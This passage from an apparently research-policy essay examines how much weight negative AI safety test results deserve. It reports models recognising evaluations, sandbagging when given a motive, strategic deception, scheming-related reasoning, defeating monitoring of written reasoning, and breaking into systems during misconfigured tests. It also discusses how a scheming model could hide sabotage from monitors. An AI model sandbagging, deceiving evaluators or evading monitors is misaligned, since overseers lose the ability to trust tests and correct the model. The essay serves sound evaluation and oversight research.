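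Delaying publication so that a company can fix faults involves a similar trade-off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors is that the company should have time to fix findings before they are published. The delay keeps attackers from exploiting an unfixed fault, but a long delay would leave the public relying on an earlier clean result that the company knows is wrong.

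### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published twelve days after Amodei's pledge, discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised to give evaluators access. The distinction in its title is sound, because access makes a sensitive search possible, but evaluators still have to carry out the search and show that it would have found the problem. Similarly, some countries have agreed to give the IAEA more access by adopting the Additional Protocol but are still waiting for its broader conclusion.

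Evaluators also need money and people. A Tech Policy Press contributor who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort in 2023 writes in *AI systems are getting more powerful* that the effort's small team had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading laboratories. Access alone would not have been enough, because one researcher with permission to read every log at a large AI company could read only a tiny fraction of them.

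*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers ask what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo is following this plan at OpenAI, where one of the four claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

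That claim is about all internal use, while Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model at some company attempted subversion in exactly one of ten equally likely periods, and that evaluators who examine that period would detect the attempt 90% of the time. Examining all ten periods and finding nothing would lower the chance to 2.4%, as in the earlier example, but examining two and finding nothing would lower it only to 17%. If the company chose those two because it already knew they contained no attempts, finding nothing there should not lower the estimate.

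## When the system under test may behave differently because it is tested

A person or an AI model that recognises an inspection can change its behaviour while the inspection lasts, and again at the next one. More trials of the same kind then add little, because the same reaction can spoil all of them. A crack in an engine disk, by contrast, is the same size whether or not anyone is inspecting it, so a better inspection may find a crack that an earlier one missed.

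### One decision behind every result

Kaur's point that every result may reflect a single choice by the model relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If the danger can affect the answers only through that choice, the answers together can't provide more information about the danger than the choice does. Evaluators who treat each answer as independent evidence and multiply the likelihood ratios will overstate what they know.

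Suppose there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model would behave well throughout the test. Otherwise, each trial has a 50% chance of exposing it. A dangerous model therefore passes a single trial 65% of the time. If harmless models always pass, the likelihood ratios are as follows.

| Clean trials | Likelihood ratio if every trial were independent | Likelihood ratio if one decision governs them all |
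|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.30 |

An evaluator who starts with a 20% probability of danger and sees ten clean trials should end up at about 7%. Another million clean trials would still leave the probability at about 7%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from the first ten trials, as if the trials were independent, would give 0.3%.

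The argument assumes that the model recognises the test and makes a single decision about it. A model that judges each conversation separately will sometimes fail to notice a test, and then more trials do help. The argument also does not supply the probability that a dangerous model would behave well, so the 30% has to come from elsewhere. It covers only evidence that depends on the model's decision, and measurements of the model's internal activity may not depend on it. Kaur says the argument does not prove how tight the limit is, and regards the value of adaptive testing for very rare harms as an open question.

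### Cars that passed in the laboratory

For decades, regulators approved cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. Two of the cars had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third generally stayed within the limit on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of building cars that behaved differently during official tests. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the problem.

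The system would have passed the laboratory test every time, even if the researchers had repeated it a hundred times. They found the problem by comparing the system's behavior in the test with its behavior in ordinary use.

Such gaps also had causes other than cheating. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the American study, reported that 15 modern diesel cars had emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. Drivers may accelerate harder than the laboratory cycle requires and drive in colder weather, so a car can pass without cheating and still pollute heavily in use. A road test can catch both cheating and this failure of coverage, even if nobody knows which one a particular car has.

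The European Union kept the laboratory test and added a road test, which became binding for new car models in September 2017. At first, a diesel car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the road test. In January 2020, the EU lowered this to 1.43 times for new models, or about 114 milligrams. The margin allows for errors in the portable measuring equipment.

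Anti-doping testing relies on surprise, and the World Anti-Doping Code lets testers visit athletes without notice. Leading athletes have to name a place and a one-hour slot each day when testers can find them, and any three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation. This works because an athlete can't clear a drug from their body between the tester's arrival and the sample. A model can change its answer as soon as it recognises a test, so a safety evaluation has to be hard to recognise as well as unannounced.

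### Recognising a test and underperforming on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. An aware model won't necessarily sandbag, just as most students try their best in an exam. On a test of propensity, an aware model might behave better than usual, which produces a false negative just as sandbagging can. Awareness can also cause a false alarm if a model misbehaves because it believes that nothing in the test is real.

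The simplest way to measure awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families tested, the newest model scored highest.

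In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found a much sharper contrast between the company's own tests and its traffic. They measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways.

| Measure | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is being evaluated | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
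| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or scored | 62–76% (alignment tests) | 0.12% |

The model recognised nearly every test when asked, but mentioned being evaluated in at most about a quarter of alignment tests. So a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. However, asking may make the model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't have. Li and colleagues treat the answer to a direct question as an upper bound on awareness, provided the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet tested.

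Rates of unprompted awareness vary widely between models. In simulated research tasks at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%, according to Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. When asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests, so its lower figure doesn't show that it was worse at this. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5's awareness was "significant, and not always verbalized".

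Sandbagging is harder to measure because evaluators have to know how well the model could have done. One solution is to give the model a reason to fail at an easy task. In December 2024, Apollo Research published an experiment in which models came across a document saying that a high arithmetic score would lead to the removal of their skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. This showed that a model of that period could sandbag when given a motive, but not how often current models do so in ordinary evaluations, where they may have no such motive.

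### Making tests harder to recognise

Souly and colleagues distinguish two signs that could reveal a test to the model. The environment can look fake, for example if a simulated tool returns an implausible result. The task can also look like a test, because few real users request work that would give a model an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

They improved the environment by imitating the software in which Claude works as a coding assistant. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one from the Institute's real use of that software and one from a simulation of similar tasks, and asked which was real. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still tell the simulation from real use when the simulated task offered an opportunity for sabotage.

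A suspicious-looking task can still give a representative result if it would look equally suspicious in real use, because the model should then behave the same way in both settings. This argument is weaker if the model can find other evidence in real use that the situation is genuine.

The Institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested. An automated grader had flagged some cases, but people reviewed a sample and found only false alarms. Two of the models often refused the safety research tasks. A model that refuses openly has no opportunity to sabotage the work covertly, so those trials add little support to the negative result. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, or might wait for some other trigger. Better simulation helps only partly with the first possibility, and hardly at all with the second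 if the trigger never appears in the test.

More realistic tests can also remove false alarms. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage almost to zero. The earlier sabotage may have been a response to the nudges or to an obviously artificial situation. The study is described as changing both, so we can't tell from its result how much each contributed.

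### Borrowing real conversations

Williams and colleagues test a new model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They take a conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then look for misbehaviour in the replies. With this method, all three measures of the model's awareness of being tested were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use, whereas on ordinary alignment tests they were about 18 to 1,500 times those values.

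The method also produces forecasts that anyone with the company's data can check after release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models. On the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. But its estimates for GPT-5.4 were not measurably better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same.

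The largest error was an underestimate, which is the dangerous direction for a safety evaluation. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched for something, 1.7 times in 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools respond. They have since improved the simulation of tools in coding work. Another model, asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

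A simulation that finds no failures doesn't rule out rare ones. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Evaluators also can't learn from old conversations what people will ask once a new model lets them do new things. Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's traffic, and forecasts based on public chats were less accurate. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with an older public collection, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

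A developer can also check conventional tests against real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested during safety evaluations with how often it did so in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to break its safeguards, where Beam sometimes pointed out the attempt. Because the comparison covers only what Beam wrote, it can't rule out that Beam was aware of being tested without mentioning it.

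### Looking for awareness inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. They find a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, weaken it and rerun the same test. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's, in which changing such patterns altered safety-relevant behaviour. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppressing awareness of testing modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests of that model. The original results for those behaviours were therefore probably somewhat too reassuring.

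If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested makes no difference, either the awareness did not affect its behaviour or the researchers suppressed only part of it. An increase in unsafe behaviour is also ambiguous, because altering internal activity can damage a model's judgement in other ways. Researchers can check for this by making similar-sized changes to unrelated patterns of activity.

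### A blind exercise with planted underperformance

In the sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues, which the AI Security Institute ran with partners, two of the five models underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd behaviors meant to mislead the investigators. The investigators did not know how many models were underperforming.

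In the first phase, the investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model they cleared was a sandbagger. They then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. In an easier practice round, they had detected one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and flagged no benign models.

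The methods differed greatly in how well they worked:

- **Reading transcripts and trying prompts** mostly misled the team. One sandbagger gave no suspicious answers that the investigators could find, and prompts sometimes improved benign models by more than they improved that sandbagger.
- **Probes**, which look for patterns of internal activity associated with deception, gave a strong and correct signal for one sandbagger. They failed on the other, and also raised false alarms about benign models.
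- **Training on one correct example of the task** restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. The team ran this on one of them during the exercise and on the other only afterwards, because it had run out of time. The same training raised a benign model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, and the team wrongly continued to suspect it.

Training that removes underperformance may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, even if it doesn't show which models were underperforming. But two successes out of two show only that the sensitivity is at least 22%, at 95% confidence. Training on a different task often failed to recover an ability that a model withheld selectively, so evaluators need correct examples of the task they care about.

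Training of this kind can show what a model is able to do, but it doesn't solve the problem for tests of propensity. Training a model to behave badly doesn't show whether it would have done so without that training.

### How much weight is left

Some people conclude that negative results are unusable for the most capable models. GPT-5.2 recognised practically every conventional test, and newer models tend to be better at this than older ones. Mowshowitz expects future versions of Claude Opus to recognise more tests and mention it less. If so, evaluators will lose the warning they now get from a model's written reasoning. Attempts to measure test awareness also depend partly on the model's cooperation. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment because models were more often distinguishing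 tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations.

Others think evaluators can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested weakens the evidence from a negative result. Li and colleagues recommend publishing awareness scores alongside safety results so that a safety case can account for them. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that awareness was not distorting Opus 4.6's results much, but qualified this with "Yet".

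Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it completes 1,000 trials without a failure but recognises 98.9% of them as tests, only the other 11 count as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 0.3% to about 24%. If it recognises 5.38% of them, 946 count and the bound barely changes. If it recognises all of them, the test provides no evidence about how often it fails in real use.

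The calculation assumes that the trials the model fails to recognise as tests are typical of the rest. That is reasonable for common faults, such as giving a false account of how it used a tool, especially in tests built from real conversations, but much less so for deliberate sabotage. The situations in which the model would be most likely to attempt sabotage may also look most like tests, so the 946 trials that count might include none in which it would have acted. A clean record on recognisable tests therefore deserves very little weight as evidence against sabotage, and nobody yet has a reliable way to quantify that weight.

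## A safety case built on negative results: Google DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme to severe harm

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because it lacked abilities that a schemer would need. Their safety case rested almost entirely on negative results. They published their tests, diagrammed the argument and listed some of its weak points, so outsiders could examine it in detail.

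### Two abilities, both necessary

DeepMind's argument concerns stealth, which is the ability to get round oversight, and situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use the relevant details of one's own deployment. It runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
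3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled. The dangers it considered were sabotage of code, research and human decisions. For situational awareness, it cited two papers as evidence of expert consensus.

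Because the harm would require both abilities, the conclusion still holds if the tests are wrong about only one. Suppose that, despite the test results, there is a 20% chance that the model has top human-level stealth and a 20% chance that it has basic situational awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 4%. But a model that recognised the tests and held back could have made both sets of results wrong, so the chance that it has both could be much closer to 20%.

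The argument also depends on how well people could stop the model, and tests of the model provide little evidence about that. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) distinguishes scheming inability, where a model can't reason as a schemer must, from harm inability, where it couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome even if nobody tried to stop it. DeepMind's conclusion is about harm, but unlike harm inability, it assumes that people are trying to stop the model.

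### Sixteen tests

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve tickets faster by breaking rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In another, the model has to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it and hide what it did. In a typical situational awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and edits its own configuration file.

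DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on stealth and set a pass rate for situational awareness. It warned that the human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The model did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and failed most of the situational awareness tests. In the decision sabotage test, however, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

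Google later ran the same tests on an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It did not consistently beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it scored much lower on a stealth test called Oversight Pattern. A stronger model is seldom much worse at a task than its predecessor, so that score may partly reflect something other than ability, such as willingness to do the task.

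### Six reviewers and twenty doubts

Barrett and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

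They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Its users break a case into claims, the evidence for each claim and the arguments that connect them. They then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine part of the case if correct. They must either resolve each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) had already applied the method to an argument that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks.

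Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the natural bias of people who write a safety case. They listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already named. They praised DeepMind for thoughtful evaluations and for an argument "unusually explicit" by the standards of public safety justifications. But DeepMind had neither estimated the risk from its own ten defeaters nor explained why that risk was acceptable. It said only that the defeaters were important and that it expected the case to hold in the near future.

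Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped to create Assurance 2.0, so the team was unlikely to question whether the method suited the case. Some of the team's complaints are about form, such as missing links in the diagram, but its objections to DeepMind's evidence don't depend on Assurance 2.0.

### Objections to the tests

Gemini 2.5 Pro might have failed some tests on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, according to Barrett and colleagues, gave no reason to rule it out and took no measures against it. This matters most for the tests of situational awareness, because a model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test and see a reason to fail it. The same results could mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro had none or that it had some and hid it. The reviewers therefore think DeepMind assumed what it was trying to show.

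The objection makes the results less valuable but not worthless. The reviewers present no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro held back, and no test could satisfy their demand for "proof" that it did not. DeepMind could still have looked harder, for example by training the model on a correct solution to one of the tasks and checking whether its score jumped, as investigators did in the AI Security Institute's blind exercise.

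The situational awareness tests are also narrow. In nine of the eleven, the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Most take place within a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up through memory. A model could also fail them by giving up too early or using tools badly.

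DeepMind never defined "basic" situational awareness, so nobody can check whether the tests measure it. Many people would count Claude Sonnet 4.5's frequent remarks that it might be in a test as basic situational awareness, but a model could make such remarks and still never think of editing a configuration file.

Only two of the five stealth tests give DeepMind's claim much support. The reviewers give real weight to the model's failure to cover its tracks and to word prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. They give less weight to the customer support test, because poor planning would produce the same low score. They are less clear about the other two tests. One appendix calls them weak evidence about stealth, since the results could reflect persuasiveness or careless oversight, while another counts them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

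### Do accidents refute a claim about scheming?

The reviewers also challenge the premise that severe harm would take top human-level stealth. DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, supported by "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph of analogy. They offer two counterexamples:

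- **CrowdStrike.** On 19 July 2024, the security company released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, though the headline of their source says "up to" £2.3 billion.
- **Knight Capital.** On 1 August 2012, the trading firm deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

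DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so it isn't a counterexample by the reviewers' own definition, though CrowdStrike probably is.

But both were accidents, and scheming is deliberate. The engineers had nothing to hide, and their companies quickly noticed the damage. A scheming model might cause one outage like CrowdStrike's, but people would then trace the change and look closely at whatever had written it. To do more harm after that, or to do harm that takes months, the model would need to stay hidden. It would also need to know which change would cause a disaster, whereas accidental disasters happen by chance among the many changes that companies make.

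The accidents therefore show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage, not that scheming is easy. A saboteur could disguise such a change as a mistake, which takes some stealth but not necessarily as much as the most skilled humans have. The reviewers mention a better example only in passing, one in which the deception was deliberate but far from undetectable. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, hid unauthorised positions behind fictitious trades. His activity set off dozens of internal alerts that the bank failed to follow up properly.

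A model may also need less situational awareness than DeepMind assumed if people give it enough access. The reviewers describe a researcher who runs a test in a sandbox with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. In that case, the model needs to be good at hacking and long-term planning, while stealth and situational awareness are helpful but not required. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Those incidents involved other models and caused far less than severe harm, but they make the reviewers' scenario more credible.

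### Which system, where and until when

DeepMind's main claim is broader than its argument. The text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, but the conclusion in the diagram is that a misaligned "AI model X" could not do severe harm of any kind in "deployment Y". Read literally, that conclusion also covers harm from misuse or from a misaligned model that does not try to hide. The abstract is more cautious, calling the models "almost certainly incapable".

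The scope of "AI model X" is also unclear. The reviewers sketched a realistic internal system with eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and human reviewers. They say DeepMind tested only the language model at the centre of such a system. Memory could give the whole system more situational awareness than the model shows alone, and software that chains together many innocent-looking actions could make the system stealthier.

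"Deployment Y" is internal use, but DeepMind did not specify whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services for billions of people. It also did not describe the oversight its argument relies on. It limited the safety case to immediate successors within four months, but did not name any measurable change that would end it sooner. Developers are trying to make models better at planning and understanding their surroundings, because those abilities make models more useful.

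Some of these gaps would matter less if DeepMind meant the safety case as a research paper, which it may have. The reviewers could not tell, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. The September 2025 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". But Google also cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where readers would expect to find reasons to think the model is safe.

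### The five conditions

The table applies the conditions for a convincing negative result to the published case.

| Condition | What DeepMind's case provides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Repeated attempts at a small set of tasks | Met for "does not reliably solve these tasks", failed for "could not cause severe harm" |
| Sensitivity | A few noisy human baselines and an arbitrary pass rate | Too little to tell |
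| Coverage | About three distinct situational awareness tests, and one of eleven system components | Failed |
| Access | A developer's full access to its own model, but almost entirely behavioural tests | Met, though DeepMind made little use of it |
| Same behaviour in tests as in use | An acknowledgement that the model might sandbag or recognise tests | Failed |

Google's later comparison gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts each. A model that never solved a challenge in 50 independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. That is fairly reassuring for stealth, because a saboteur that succeeds one time in 20 will probably be caught early if somebody is watching. It is less reassuring for situational awareness, because a model that notices something useful one time in 20 loses nothing on the other 19 attempts and may be able to store what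 it learns.

Neither figure comes close to supporting "could not". Barrett and colleagues write that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

The tests' sensitivity is hard to judge because the case lacks good positive controls. For stealth, the ideal control would be people known to be exceptionally good at covert work. The model's failure would show much only if those people passed the same tests. For situational awareness, the control would be a model known to have just enough of it, and nobody can choose one until DeepMind defines "basic".

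As the developer, DeepMind could have examined the model's internal activity or trained it to reveal hidden abilities, but the reviewers say it did neither for this safety case. The reviewers had no special access to the model, but DeepMind released its evaluations, so other researchers can run them on any model they can access.

A group of lawmakers complained that the model card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also objected that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing. DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments.

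### How Google has used the argument since

The published review contains no rebuttal from DeepMind, and Google has continued to use the argument. When outside evaluators tested Gemini 3 Pro, they found a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google responded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. It still called this approach exploratory and set no formal criteria for accepting risk, but in practice it used a negative result about ability to offset a positive result about behaviour. If the negative result was wrong, Google's reassurance would fail for a model already found to have a propensity to deceive.

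Ten days before the review came out, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gave stealth and situational awareness a formal threshold. A model reaches it when Google can't rule out, without extra safeguards, that the model could significantly undermine human control. Google will then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. It requires a full safety case only at its higher, "critical" thresholds, which don't include this one. A model that reaches none of the thresholds automatically counts as an acceptable risk, so a false negative on these tests could lead Google to skip the extra assessment.

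Google's reports on later models make this more worrying. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of the model's safety results, criticizes Google for reporting improvements on its research and misalignment tests without details, and for concluding that the model was too inconsistent to reach the thresholds. But an inconsistent model still has the ability, and the risk depends on how often it could fail and still cause harm.

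Other researchers have moved away from inability arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case but relies mainly on controls around the model. It says that many of its defeaters "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" and that there is a strong case for removing the inability branch.

DeepMind has also begun to study whether models would scheme if they could. *AutoHoney*, one of its later papers, places realistic opportunities for sabotage in working codebases and describes language models as nearing the point where they may be capable of scheming. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and up to 8% when an automated auditor tried to provoke it. Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models.

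Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation and on controls around the model, and its weapons risk assessment has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. According to Mowshowitz, Argon is much more aware of being evaluated, and it can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive, though it then does worse on hard tasks. It would therefore be much harder to argue that Argon lacks stealth and situational awareness than it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

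## How to report what was and was not checked

A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead and finds none reports something like "below the detection limit of 3.3 micrograms per litre" rather than "none". It calculates this limit from the instrument's measurement errors. Suppose readings for lead-free water scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 microgram per litre. If the laboratory counts any reading above 1.6 as lead, it will wrongly report lead in 5% of tests on lead-free water. It will also miss the lead half the time in water that contains 1.6 micrograms per litre. The chance of detection reaches 95% only at about 3.3 micrograms per litre, so that is the smallest amount the laboratory can claim it would have found. The chemist Lloyd Currie set out this reasoning in 1968, though laboratories still differ on details such as the percentages.

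When a laboratory finds no lead in a water sample, it should report the result as "below" the lowest concentration its test can detect, so that the customer knows how sensitive the test was. The World Health Organization's guideline for lead is 10 micrograms per litre. If a laboratory with a poor instrument reports "below 30", the customer can see that the water might still exceed the guideline. If laboratories wrote "none", customers couldn't tell a good instrument from a poor one. AI evaluators can report sensitivity in the same way by replacing "we found no failures" with "the failure rate is below 0.57%, at 95% confidence".

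### How auditors word what they could not check

Auditors use fixed wording to show how much work they did. ISAE 3000 is an international standard for checking information other than past financial statements, such as a company's emissions figures. It allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion that the figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and writes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. The auditor must also summarise the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

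An auditor who does only the work required for limited assurance therefore can't use the stronger sentence. Even limited assurance requires some searching, and an auditor who notices a sign of a serious error must investigate further before writing that nothing came to their attention.

A second standard, ISA 705, covers audits in which the auditor found an error in the financial statements or lacked evidence. The auditor's opinion depends on which of these happened and on how much of the accounts the problem could affect.

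| Problem | Serious, but confined to part of the accounts | Serious and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" the part in question. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and writes that they were "engaged to audit" the accounts, rather than that they audited them. They also can't approve an individual account in the same report, because readers might take that as reassurance about the rest.

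If managers block part of the work, the auditor asks them to allow it. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the gap could have widespread effects, the auditor resigns where possible, or otherwise disclaims an opinion.

An outside evaluator of an AI model could follow the same rules. If the developer refused access to the model's coding tools, the evaluator could report that its tests found no dangerous hacking ability but did not cover what the model might do with those tools. If the developer supplied a different version from the one it released, the evaluator should state that it can give no opinion on the released model. The IAEA makes a similar distinction when it limits a conclusion to "declared" nuclear material.

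The audit wording "nothing has come to our attention" works partly because auditing standards also specify a minimum amount of work. AI evaluators have no agreed minimum, so an evaluator who used the same wording might have spent a day or a year looking. Until there is an agreed minimum, evaluators have to describe the work they did.

### The STREAM checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard list of what developers should disclose about a dangerous-capability test. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups.

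| Group | Criteria | Most important for a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would rule the capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, and whether anyone checked an automated grader |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and how the testers brought out the model's ability |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score and the number of runs |
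| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test |
| Interpretation | 5 | What would show that the conclusion was wrong, and how long the developer had to study the results before release |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to a typical test. A developer gets partial credit for giving the minimum details and full credit for giving all or most of the rest. The score measures how well a developer describes a test, so a poor test can score highly if it is described well enough for readers to see that it is poor.

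A rule-out condition is a test result that would count against a dangerous level of skill, such as a score below that of human experts. A falsification condition is later evidence that would make the developer withdraw its overall conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues also ask whether the developer registered these conditions before testing. If it did not, it could see a high score and then decide that it was not high enough to matter.

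### Three system cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and all three authors then settled the analysts' disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly for some test in at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving example questions, full details of elicitation and specific falsification conditions. Because the companies disclosed different things, the reporting on any one test met far fewer criteria than the combined 16. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

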